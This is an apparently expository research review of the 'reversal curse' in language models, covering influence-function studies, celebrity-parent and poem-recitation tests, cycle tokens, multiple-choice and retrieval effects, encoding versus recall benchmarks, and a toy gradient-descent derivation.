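Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the output, and L is the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix describing how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse shrinks changes that would quickly make the model worse on the rest of its training data.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, calculated such scores for pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. They searched part of the training text for the sequences that most influenced the George Washington output. These sequences consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before Washington's name. For the larger models, the wording varied a lot, but the order stayed the same.

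That could reflect how people write about Washington. So the researchers wrote sentences about fictional things and calculated how much influence each would have if it were in the training data. For one set, the prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the output was "Zorald Pfaff". Reworded versions of this fact kept a high influence as long as the name came after the rest of the information. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, though not to zero.

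To find out where the remaining influence came from, the researchers deleted the presidency of Astrobia from the reversed sentence and left only the name. The score hardly changed. A sentence that starts with "Zorald Pfaff" makes the model slightly more likely to produce that name but doesn't connect the name to the office. Sentences about "gleem", an invented substance composed of "hydrogenium and oxium", gave the same result. These results also fit the fine-tuning experiments, in which a description raised the probability of the correct name no more than that of a random name.

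The effect extends to translation. One query consisted of an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Of the 100 most influential sequences, most also had English before Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages in these sequences and report that the influence fell at least tenfold. Their printed example shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. A sequence with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020, so the English text added little when it came second.

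They suggest that this happens because a transformer handles the words it has read and the words it is about to predict in different layers. When the office comes first, the lower layers represent the office and the upper layers produce the name, and the reverse happens when the name comes first. The layers have separate weights, so what the lower layers learn about the name does not automatically reach the upper layers that must produce it. The influence scores are consistent with this account but do not test it directly.

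The scores depend on several approximations:

- The formula is linear, so it describes a very small change to the training data and extrapolates from there.
- The classical theory assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large models do not reach. The scores therefore approximate a related quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which measures the effect of an example while holding the model close to its final weights and outputs.
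- The Hessian is too large to invert. The researchers replaced it with a simpler matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and compressed that with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. The 52-billion-parameter model needed a further simplification within each layer.
- The calculation covers only the weights of the MLP layers and leaves out attention.

As a result, the scores show how a sentence would affect a model near the end of its training. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders during training, through larger changes that a linear estimate misses. The experiments on models trained from scratch make this less likely for isolated facts, because those models completed training and still failed to generalise this way. The influence scores make it less likely that the failure is a quirk of synthetic training text.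 Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the calculation, because the models are private.

### Celebrities and their parents

In the best-known test on real people, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the parent's name from each pair and asked for a child. It named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 33% of the pairs. The paper also gives a figure of 28%, which may be an average over the attempts.

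The 79% and the 33% come from different sets of questions. The researchers asked GPT-4 to name the child only for pairs where it had correctly named the parent, so the comparable score for naming the parent is 100%. This selection probably exaggerates the gap, because a model will tend to do worse on a second test of facts chosen because it passed the first. The result also depends on the prompt, in which the researchers told the model to answer "I don't know" when it was unsure and included an example of that answer. They noted that slightly different wording might have raised the scores.

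Refusals could also have lowered the score. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, and a question about a little-known person's children could trigger a refusal. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested models from Meta's Llama-1 family that had been pretrained but not trained further to respond to users. They measured the probability each model assigned to the correct name. Every model was much better at identifying the parent than the child, so refusal training cannot be the whole explanation. The selection problem is also smaller here, because the pairs were chosen using a different model.

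Berglund and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li's inverse searches on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence of the curse in pretrained models, but those tests have the same weakness as the celebrity test, because the models' training text is unknown.

### Order and rarity

A model could fail to name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son for two reasons. Its training text may have stated the fact mostly with his name first, and the model may be unable to reverse it. Or her name may have been so rare in that text that the model can recall little when given it, whatever order the facts appeared in. The celebrity test cannot separate these explanations, because the famous name usually both appears more often and comes first.

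Correct answers are just as hard to interpret, because many of the 33% of pairs that GPT-4 got right may have appeared in its training data with the parent first.

Even a very large training set doesn't contain every fact in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* attributes this to Zipf's law, an observed pattern in which a few items are extremely common and a very large number are rare. Many facts appear only once in the training text, usually in just one order.

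A simple calculation shows how much frequency matters. Suppose that each mention of a fact has a probability q of using the less common order, and that mentions are independent. The probability that n mentions never use that order is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1, the chance of missing an order is 90% for a fact with one mention, 35% for a fact with ten and about 0.5% for a fact with fifty. Websites copy from each other, so real mentions are not independent and the true chance is probably higher. Collecting more text moves some facts from one mention to ten, but it also adds new facts with only one. The curse therefore persists among rare facts even as it becomes harder to notice among common ones.

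Models can also fail to reverse facts about famous people, because a famous person can be connected to an obscure one. Millions of pages may mention Tom Cruise, but a model's ability to identify him from his mother's name depends on how many of them give her name before his.

One experiment on ordinary text keeps the facts fixed while changing their order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* tested models with 1.4 billion parameters and counted an answer as correct if any of ten attempts named the right person. After ordinary training on one trillion tokens, a model given the name of a celebrity's parent named the celebrity 3.2% of the time. A second model, trained on the same text plus a copy with the word order reversed, scored 10.4%. Names stayed intact in a small part of the reversed data. A third model, trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, scored only 3.9%, so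 the amount of training does not explain the second model's higher score.

This suggests that the first model's training text contained facts about these families that the model couldn't use when given the parent's name. But the scores are low, and the gain depended on how the researchers reversed the text. When they reversed it token by token, the score was also 3.9%. The ordinary models did no better at naming a celebrity's parent, scoring 2.7% and 3.9%. A small model that can rarely name a celebrity's parents has little knowledge to reverse, so testing it can't reveal the gap found in GPT-4.

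### Tests on newer models

The difference between directions persists in models released since 2023. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found that recall failures particularly affect reverse questions and rarely mentioned facts.

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, looked more closely at the role of fame. They used parent–child pairs from Wikidata, a public database, and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, among them Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In their main dataset every child has an English Wikipedia article. When the models had to complete a sentence such as "Susana Dosamantes's child is", they rarely named a true child. The researchers therefore gave them lists of candidates and compared two ways of choosing:

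- **Parent first.** The model reads "Susana Dosamantes's child is" and scores each candidate as the next words. The researchers then subtract a score for how likely the name is in general, so that famous names don't win automatically.
- **Child first.** The model reads "Paulina Rubio's parent is", and the same for every other candidate, and scores "Susana Dosamantes" as the next words each time.

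Bayes' rule implies that the two methods should agree. For any consistent set of probabilities,

log p(child | parent) − log p(child) = log p(parent | child) − log p(parent)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so both sides rank the candidates in the same order. The models' probabilities are not consistent in this way. With the parent-first sentence, the top candidate for Dosamantes's child was the actor Diego Luna, or Odiseo Bichir after the researchers corrected for how common each name was. With the child-first sentence, the top candidate was her real daughter, Paulina Rubio.

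The researchers repeated this for 512 parents, with 64 candidates each. The child-first sentence identified the right child 88% of the time, and the corrected parent-first sentence 73%. When the wrong candidates had names similar to the right child's, the figures were 71% and 56%. The child-first sentence also did much better when parent and child had different surnames, so that a shared surname could not have revealed the answer.

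Seo and Lim then collected 1,024 pairs in which the parent was the well-known one and had an English Wikipedia article, while the child had none. Models did better with the parent-first sentence on these pairs, and the average difference between the two sentences shifted by about 19 percentage points. In both datasets, models did better when the sentence began with the famous person, whether the question asked for the parent or the child. This rules out the idea that models are better with the word "parent" than with the word "child", or that parents are easier to identify because people have only two.

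Seo and Lim's test does not separate the effect of reversal from the effect of rarity. Subtracting a name's general probability corrects for models seldom producing obscure names, but an obscure name may still be a weak cue because it rarely appeared in the training text. Seo and Lim suggest that text about a famous person more often makes that person the subject of the sentence, in which case word order would be the cause. They could not check this against the training text, and their two datasets also differ in historical period and kinds of names. Choosing from a list is also easier than free recall, so the percentages don't show how often the models would have produced the answer without one.

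In 2023, Berglund and colleagues proposed a more direct check, which uses entity linking to find facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data. Entity linking identifies the person or thing that each mention in a text refers to, and earlier research had already applied it to the training data of the open models GPT-J and BLOOM. An experimenter could then compare the one-order facts with equally common facts that appear in both orders. Song lyrics and poems offer a simpler comparison, since neighbouring lines are about equally common and nearly every copy prints them in the same order.

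## Reciting memorised texts backwards

In the US national anthem, "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" comes just before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". A model that has memorised the anthem can continue from the earlier line to the later one. In the backward task, the model is given the later line and has to produce the earlier one, with the words within each line kept in their normal order.

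Asking a model for the line before a given one is a simpler test than asking it to reverse a fact, because the model doesn't have to turn one relation into another, such as "mother" into "son". It has to interpret little more than the word "before". Apart from refrains, each line also has only one line directly before it. Rarity matters less too, because neighbouring lines usually appear together, although people quote some famous lines alone.

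The score for the next line shows whether the model has memorised the text at all. Allen-Zhu and Li tried Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and some lesser-known Chinese poems, but ChatGPT often couldn't continue these even forwards. They left these texts out of their main results because a failure to recite them backwards would have meant little.

### Novels, idioms and couplets

The largest gap comes from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Allen-Zhu and Li took 2,873 pairs of neighbouring sentences from the novel and asked GPT-4 for the sentence before or after a given one. They used only sentences of 50 to 300 characters, to avoid short ones like "What is his name?" GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time.

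Allen-Zhu and Li also used 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms, such as *shí shì qiú shì*, "seek truth from facts". They hid one character and asked the model to fill it in. If the first character is missing, the model has to work backwards from the other three. They chose idioms partly because people find this task easy. They estimated, but did not measure, that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get the first character right over 80% of the time. For a fourth set, they took 233 well-known pairs of lines from Chinese poems and hid one line of each pair. They report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had great difficulty with the backward versions of their tasks. All of these tests date from the summer of 2023.

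Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, ran a larger poem test on newer models. They collected 496 pairs of famous lines and asked for the line after or before the one given, with no examples and no extra training. They compared two next-token models with their own masked diffusion model, LLaDA. The preprint of February 2025 gives these scores:

| Model | Next line | Preceding line | Difference in points |
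|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 |

Nie and colleagues write that LLaDA beat both of the other models backwards "by a large margin". Its lead over Qwen is only 4.4 points, or about 22 lines out of 496, which could be chance. Its lead over GPT-4o is more convincing. But the best evidence for LLaDA is that it did almost as well backwards as forwards, although it had memorised far fewer of these poems than GPT-4o.

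The three models had different training data, so the comparison is not controlled. LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. Nie and colleagues also trained next-token models on the same data as LLaDA, but used them for other tests. Differences in training data could easily explain why one model has memorised more poems than another. They less plausibly explain the gap between forward and backward recitation within one model, unless one model's data contained many more reversed couplets than the others'.

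GPT-4o's 34.3% is also far above the 0.8% that GPT-4 scored on *Pride and Prejudice*. The two tests used different models, so the difference in texts may not fully explain the gap. But many school exercises and quizzes use famous couplets, and when a question gives the second line and its answer gives the first, the lines appear on the web in reverse order. Few people have any reason to do this with neighbouring sentences of a novel.

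Models sometimes answer with a related line instead of the correct one. When asked what comes before a line by the eighth-century poet Wang Wei about a quiet night and an empty spring mountain, GPT-4o gave the opening of another Wang Wei poem, about an empty mountain after rain. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error with the anthem. GPT-4 could name the line after "Gave proof through the night", but when asked for the preceding line, it gave "O'er the ramparts we watch'd", from earlier in the same stanza. Llama 3 405B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or eliminate wrong answers.

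These models gave the wrong line, but it came from the right song or the right author. This is a milder failure than in the experiments on invented people, where a description made the correct name no more likely than a random one. A line of a famous text is evidently a good cue for the whole text, so there may be another way to get from a line to the one before it.

### Repeated phrases as a route back

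The Bible was an exception in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, because ChatGPT could often name the verse before a given verse. It wrote down the number of the given verse, say 9:5, subtracted one, and recited verse 9:4. This works because web pages print the number sometimes before a verse and sometimes after it, so the model can go from a verse to its number and from a number to its verse while recalling text only in the order it appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that this is not a true inverse search, and suggest adding line numbers to important documents before training.

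Nwadike and colleagues argue that ordinary repeated phrases can serve the same purpose as verse numbers. A search by Bayes' rule would require the model to score every possible preceding line. With a vocabulary of v tokens there are vᵏ sequences of length k, so a line of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10⁵⁰ candidates, which is far too many to score. The model needs a short list of candidates, which the given line doesn't directly supply.

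A repeated phrase can supply it. Suppose a training text has the form

e₁ e₂ e₃ e₁

where each symbol is a token or a longer passage. The task is to get from e₃ back to e₂. The model has never seen e₂ follow e₃. But it has seen e₁ follow e₃, at the end of the text, and e₂ follow e₁, at the beginning. By predicting forward twice it moves from e₃ to e₁ and then to e₂, which is the passage before the one it started from. Nwadike and colleagues call this loop a self-referencing causal cycle, and e₁ a cycle token.

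The repeated phrase in the anthem is "star-spangled banner". A model that starts from a line in the last stanza and keeps reciting soon reaches this phrase, which is also the song's title. Many pages print the lyrics after the title, so the model can then recite from the first line to the line just before its starting point. The phrase appears 73 times in the anthem's Wikipedia article, so it has many chances to act as a link.

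To test the idea, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 100 short sequences of numbers, such as 79, 155, 264, 79, where the repeated 79 is the cycle token. When given 264, the model learned to continue with 79 and 155 with 100% accuracy. It also succeeded when they replaced single numbers with longer sequences, and when they put up to 64 unrelated tokens between the starting point and the cycle token. The longest sequences took much longer to learn unless each token had a larger embedding. The link could also run through a separate training sequence.

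In one variation, the model trained on the sequences e₁ e₂ e₃ and e₃ e₁ e₄, and was again tested on going from e₃ through e₁ to e₂. It failed because after "e₃ e₁" it always predicted e₄, which had followed those two tokens in training. Nwadike and colleagues consider this desirable, since it shows that the model takes context into account. But it also seriously limits the mechanism in real text. In the successful basic experiment, the training sequence stopped at the second e₁, so nothing competed with e₂ as the next token. A web page that repeats a title usually continues with other text, and a model that has just recited the last stanza may well follow the page instead of returning to the lyrics.

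A repeated phrase can also have several continuations. When the researchers trained the model with several continuations after the cycle token, it split its probability evenly among them. It picked the intended one half the time when there were two candidates and a quarter of the time when there were four. The researchers see this result as positive because the right continuation is always among a few likely ones, whereas a blind guess would range over the whole vocabulary.

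### Reciting first and choosing afterwards

Nwadike and colleagues turned this into a way of prompting large models, with separate steps for finding candidates and choosing between them:

1. Ask the model for the lines surrounding the given line, or for everything it knows about that line.
2. Ask it to find the preceding line in what it has just written.

The first step lets the model recite the lines in the order it learned them. By the second step, both lines are in the prompt, so the model can read the answer there.

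The researchers report that this worked on 100% of their texts with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, for any complete and intelligible sentence. They report using 50 texts, but their appendix lists 42. Most are nursery rhymes, and the rest include songs, poems and speeches such as Martin Luther King's "I have a dream". The 100% is a share of texts rather than lines, and their examples of direct questions failing come mainly from the anthem, so it is hard to say how much the method improved results on the other texts. "Jack and Jill" is also short enough to recite in full. A sentence from the middle of a novel would be harder, because the model would have to identify where to start reciting.

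The method's success is good evidence that these models had stored the preceding lines and could produce them when reciting from left to right. It is weaker evidence for cycle tokens, because a model might recognise a nursery rhyme from one line and recite it from the top without the title recurring in the text. To separate these explanations, one could train a model on poems with and without repeated titles and compare how well it recalls the preceding lines. The researchers acknowledge that tracing a large model's recall to specific phrases in its training data would take further work, which is difficult when that data is not public.

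All the large models in these tests are at least a year and a half old, and the direct questions gave them little room to reason before answering. The poem prompts told the model to output only the line. A model that reasons at length could first recite the stanza in its reasoning, and a correct answer would then not show that it can recall a line directly from the one after it.

### Backward recall in people

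People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues cite five psychological studies that found this, and mention the alphabet, which most people recite more slowly from Z to A. They add that they know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their models.

People may recall memorised text in much the same way as language models. They may also learn sequences in one direction, and recite them backwards by recalling them forwards and rearranging the parts. Someone asked for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" will probably start singing under their breath from somewhere earlier and stop when they reach it, which is very close to the two-step prompt. Facts seem different because people rehearse them both ways. A student learning that *casa* means "house" may repeat the pair back and forth until each word calls up the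 other, which gives the student training data in both orders.

The opposing view is that people don't need the rehearsal. Berglund and colleagues take it as obvious that a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. Fine-tuned models could not do this with invented people, even after training on 30 paraphrases of each fact. If a person can do it after hearing the sentence once, without rehearsing it, then the model's failure is different in kind and not just in degree.

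The cited studies don't show which of these views is right. At least two of them deal with digit recall and working memory, where people repeat a list they have just seen or heard. For a model, this is closer to repeating a list in its prompt, which it can usually reverse, than to recalling a fact it learned in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for idioms does concern long-term memory, but Chinese pupils may have practised filling in any of an idiom's four characters.

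For memorised verse, the first view seems more plausible, since people and models both do well once they can recite. The comparison is still open for single facts. Settling it would take an experiment in which people learn invented facts in one order, while another task keeps them from rehearsing, and then answer reverse questions days later.

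## Is the reversed fact absent or only hard to recall?

A model that finds the line before a given one by reciting the whole verse must have that line in its weights, even if a direct question fails to bring it out. The invented celebrities look like a harder case, because a description did not make the right name any more likely than a wrong one. Whether the reversed fact is missing there depends on which of three claims is meant:

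- The weights contain no link from B to A, so a prompt that gives B does nothing to favour A.
- The weights contain the fact, but only a prompt that includes A brings it out.
- The model can use the fact to answer a reverse query if it gets help, such as a list of names, the original text or time to reason.

All three can be true at once. A printed phone book has no index from numbers to names, but it contains enough information to identify the owner of any number in it. Finding the owner is quick if you have a short list of possible names, but otherwise you would have to read the whole book.

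### What forward knowledge implies

For a model, the equivalent of checking a short list is Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) ∝ p(A) p(B | A)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each name is the product of the two factors on the right, divided by the sum of these products over all the names.

Suppose that B is "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and that there are three equally likely candidates, Daphne Barrington, Owen Larkspur and Keith Silverton. After Barrington's name, the model gives the description a probability of 0.5. After each of the other names, it gives 0.01. The prior p(A) is the same for all three and cancels out, so the probability that the director is Barrington is

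0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96

The forward direction alone therefore identifies her with 96% confidence, although no training sentence put the film before her name.

The result depends on the names' prior probabilities and on the number of candidates. If Barrington's name were a hundred times rarer than each of the others, her probability would fall to 20%. With 1,000 equally likely names, and a probability of 0.01 for the description after each wrong name, it would be about 5%. But a description several words long should be much less likely than that after a wrong name. If the description's probability after each wrong name were 0.00001, Barrington's probability would be 98% even among 1,000 names.

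The model does not perform this search in free recall. The search would take a separate forward prediction for every candidate, but the model has to produce the first token of its answer in a single pass through its layers. A network could conceivably learn to check many names in parallel within one pass, but this would not have lowered its loss on the forward sentences it trained on.

### Multiple-choice questions

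A multiple-choice question puts the names into the prompt, where the model can use its forward knowledge of each one. Lin and colleagues compared this format with open questions. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, on the name-first and description-first facts about invented celebrities. They scored open answers by their word overlap with the true answer. Each multiple-choice question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The ranges below cover the six models:

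| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | the description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | the description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | the name | 5–11% | 24–28% |

In the second row, the reversal curse appears in open questions and nearly disappears in multiple choice. Given the film, the models almost never came up with Barrington's name, but they usually picked it from a list. The wrong options came from the same set of facts, so the models could not just choose the one name they had seen in training. A model with no information about who directed the film would have scored 25%.

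The models could have achieved this score without a link from the film to the name, by starting from each name in the list and checking whether it led to the film. The description-first facts suggest that they did this, because the models passed the multiple-choice test only when training had taught them to get from the name to the description. If they had stored a link that worked both ways, or had learned only that a name and a description occurred in the same document, they should have passed on both kinds of fact.

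The third row is the strangest result. When asked an open question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies", these models could usually name Uriah Hawthorne. When his name was one of four options, they did no better than chance. Bayes' rule explains why checking each name would fail here, because the models never learned what follows "Uriah Hawthorne". It doesn't explain why they failed to use the description in the question, which was enough to produce the name when there were no options. Having to answer with a letter isn't the reason either, since models passed the same kind of test on name-first facts when the question gave the name.

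### A bias towards starting from names

Lin and colleagues propose that whenever a prompt contains a person's name, language models start from that name to recall a biographical fact, a tendency they call a "thinking bias". When a question gives a description and offers four names as options, the models start from the names instead of the description.

To test this, the researchers told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and the options were names, the fact began with a name 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the training order. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose Pendleton, which was wrong. The original chat models, without fine-tuning, also showed the bias on questions about 149 real celebrities.

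This is only moderate evidence, because English sentences about people often start with their names and a model's written explanation may not match how it usually reaches its answers. Writing the fact down also changed the models' accuracy. When the question gave the description of a name-first fact, accuracy in the four models fell from 65–72% to 33–60%. For description-first facts, it rose from 25–29% to 28–48%. If a model starts its sentence with the wrong name, it can copy the description from the question to finish it, and the sentence then supports the wrong answer.

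The researchers also took a second measurement that doesn't rely on written explanations. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much one token affects the model's answer through attention. In the middle and later layers of two Llama 2 models, names affected the answer more than descriptions did, whether the names appeared in the question or in the options.

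Attempts to train the bias away failed:

- Training for 20 passes through the description-first facts instead of 3 left multiple-choice accuracy at about chance.
- Adding solved multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped with questions about those people but not with the rest. It made no difference whether the solved questions came during the main training or after it, or whether they included written recall steps.
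- Training with a fill-in-the-blank objective, which raised open reverse scores on name-first facts to about 90%, left the description-first facts at 25–33% in multiple choice.

The same pattern appeared in models with 70 billion parameters and in a dataset of invented books and their plots, where models passed the multiple-choice test only for facts that started with the title. Name length isn't the cause, since the pattern persisted with invented names that were as long as the descriptions.

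The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the pretraining text. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, they found that 76.9% have a person's name in the subject. They see a strong causal link between this imbalance and the bias, but the count shows only that the imbalance exists. They acknowledge that measuring its effect would require access to the models' pretraining data or training a new model from scratch.

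### Putting the training text back into the prompt

Another way to help the model is to show it the sentence it trained on. Lampinen and colleagues did this with the small transformers that scored close to zero on the held-out facts of their Simple Reversals dataset. They put at least one relevant training document and several irrelevant ones before each test question. They call this oracle retrieval because the experimenters know which document contains the answer, so no search system has to find it.

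With the right document in the prompt, the model answered the held-out reverse queries very well. Irrelevant documents did not substantially improve its answers, so the extra text alone was not responsible. The retrieval model also did not have more text to learn from, because the researchers calculated no loss on the retrieved documents.

The model first had to learn to use the retrieved documents. When the researchers removed the training examples that state a fact in both directions side by side, accuracy with retrieval dropped to about 12%, even though the model had received retrieved documents throughout training. Retrieval helped less on their more natural dataset of categories and properties, which lacks such clean examples.

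Retrieval alone can't show that the weights contain the fact, because the prompt supplies it again. But the model could already recall the same facts in the forward direction without help, though it could not get from B to the forward sentence.

Ordinary search software can find a document by any word in it, whichever entity comes first, so chat systems that look up documents before answering are a practical remedy for the reversal curse. They fail when the search misses the right document, a problem oracle retrieval avoids by always supplying it. Lampinen and colleagues compare retrieval with episodic memory, the human memory for particular experiences. Adding reversed facts to the training data is an alternative, but someone then has to guess in advance which questions people will ask. With retrieval, the system works out a document's implications only when a question needs them.

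### Encoding and recall in large models

The experiments on invented facts used small or fine-tuned models. Calderon and colleagues looked for the same distinction in 13 web-trained models. They separated encoding, whether the weights contain a fact, from recall, whether the model can produce that fact in answer to a question. They tested both through the models' answers because most of the models' weights are not public.

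Their benchmark, WikiProfile, consists of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One comes from an article about the Scottish band Love and Money, which says that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band appears first in the article, so it is A and Paterson is B. The researchers asked each question eight times and calculated the score

g = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers)

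A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks. In one, the model continues the article from just before "Bobby Paterson". In the other, it reads the same passage and answers a question about the bassist. A fact counts as known if g is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask which band he formed with members of Friends Again.

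By this measure, GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without reasoning before answering, they recalled only 62% and 72%. Most of their failures were therefore on facts they could complete when given the preceding text from the original passage.

Reverse questions accounted for more of these failures than forward ones. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of the forward questions and 74% of the reverse ones, again without reasoning first. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When the questions were multiple choice with four options, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. The pattern also held when the researchers included facts that were not encoded, and when they compared only questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place.

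Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, and that the models have the association in both directions. The evidence supports the first claim well, but it doesn't establish the second. In both encoding tasks, the model is given A and has to produce B, so success shows only that it has the forward fact. The multiple-choice results don't establish the second claim either, because a model can answer correctly by checking each option in the forward direction, as Lin's fine-tuned models probably did. Some wrong options are also easy to rule out. For example, one wrong answer to the question about Paterson's band is Friends Again, which the question names as a different group.

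The nine-point gap for GPT-5 is far smaller than the gap for invented celebrities, but this doesn't mean newer models have learned to reverse facts. The training text is not public, and many of these facts probably appear on the web in both orders. The order in a Wikipedia article is only a rough guide to the order in the rest of the training text.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning lets a model produce candidate answers and check them. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, which reduced the gap between the two from nine points to two. Reasoning narrowed the gap in nine of the 13 models.

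Reasoning improved GPT-5 and the other models whose training included it in two ways. They were more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and they were more consistent. The first improvement could be luck, since a model that reasons may give more varied answers, but more variety should not make it more consistent. Three of the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step, were also more likely to give at least one correct answer but were less consistent, and reasoning did not narrow their gap between the two directions.

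Another possibility is that the models infer the answer from other facts. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but could not recall without it, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model recall stored facts. They acknowledge that inference could explain part of the difference, since a model that has not encoded one fact about a band may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

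Chaudhry and colleagues found that reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much less with the invented celebrities, probably because candidates are harder to find. A question about a bassist and Friends Again suggests Scottish bands of the 1980s, so a model can list several and check who played in them. An invented free-diver has no connection to the model's other knowledge, so the model can only try whatever invented names it happens to recall. A model may therefore fail to recall a fact stored in its weights if no related fact narrows the search.

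### Why the log-probability test found no trace

In Berglund and colleagues' log-probability test, a description did not make the correct name more likely than a random one. This seems to contradict the success of multiple choice on the same dataset. But the log-probability prompt contains only the description, so the model has to produce the name, whereas the multiple-choice prompt also contains the name, and the model has to recognise it. A strong link from name to description, with no link back, would produce both results.

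The conflict looks worse than it is because p(A | B) stands for two different quantities. One is the probability obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the model's forward knowledge, such as the 96% for Barrington. The other is the probability the model assigns to her name after a prompt about her film. The two can differ, as Seo and Lim's test on real families showed.

For isolated facts learned in one order, the evidence therefore supports all three claims, provided that the first refers only to a direct link from B to A, not to the information as a whole. Coda-Forno and colleagues also report that even masked training gave 0% reversal accuracy when the model never had to predict A, which suggests that free recall of A requires practice in producing it.

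A model may also have a weak reverse link for facts from the web. Its training data may include a few pages that mention Bobby Paterson before his band, enough for the model to favour the right name slightly but not to rank it first. The log-probability test could distinguish a weak link from a missing one, because a weak link would make the correct name more likely than a random name of similar fame. The test needs the model's probabilities, which most of the companies behind the models in WikiProfile don't provide. Researchers could run it on the four open Gemma 3 models, for which Calderon and colleagues scored only the sampled answers.

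## Proofs about gradient descent in one-layer models

Berglund and colleagues explained the missing link from B back to A by myopic gradient steps, while Grosse and colleagues pointed to the separate layers that handle the words read and the words predicted. We can test the gradient explanation in a model small enough for us to follow every weight through training.

### A table with four tokens

If a model predicts the next token from the current one alone, everything it learns fits in a table of logits, with one row for each input token and one column for each next token. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A1, B1, A2 and B2. If all the logits start at zero, the softmax gives every token a probability of 0.25.

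Now train the model on "A1 then B1". The loss, −log p(B1 | A1), depends only on the A1 row. Its gradient there is the predicted probability of each token, minus 1 for the token that actually came next. With the columns in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, that is (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25). A gradient step of size 1 subtracts these numbers from the row, which becomes (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25). The new probability is

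p(B1 | A1) = e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) ≈ 0.475

Ten such steps would bring it to about 0.92. None of the entries in the B1 row affect the loss, so the row doesn't change and p(A1 | B1) stays at exactly 0.25 however long training lasts.

Suppose the training data also contains the second pair in both orders. After one step on each of the sentences "A1 then B1", "A2 then B2" and "B2 then A2", the probabilities are:

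| Current token | Next: A1 | Next: B1 | Next: A2 | Next: B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| A2 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| B2 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model now predicts the second pair in both directions, but this doesn't help with the first pair, because the B1 and B2 rows have no weights in common. The transformers trained on Simple Reversals failed in the same way after seeing 19,800 reversed facts. If the text continues after B1, as in "A1 then B1 then A2", training does change the B1 row, but toward predicting A2, and p(A1 | B1) drops below 0.25.

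Language models don't store a separate number for every pair of tokens. A more compact design gives each token an input vector, which the model uses when the token is in the context, and an output vector, which it uses to score the token as a prediction. The logit of B after A is the dot product of A's input vector and B's output vector, and a training step on "A then B" brings them closer together. The logit of A after B uses B's input vector and A's output vector instead. The step doesn't move B's input vector, and it moves A's output vector only a little, because A is one of the many wrong answers that the step makes less likely.

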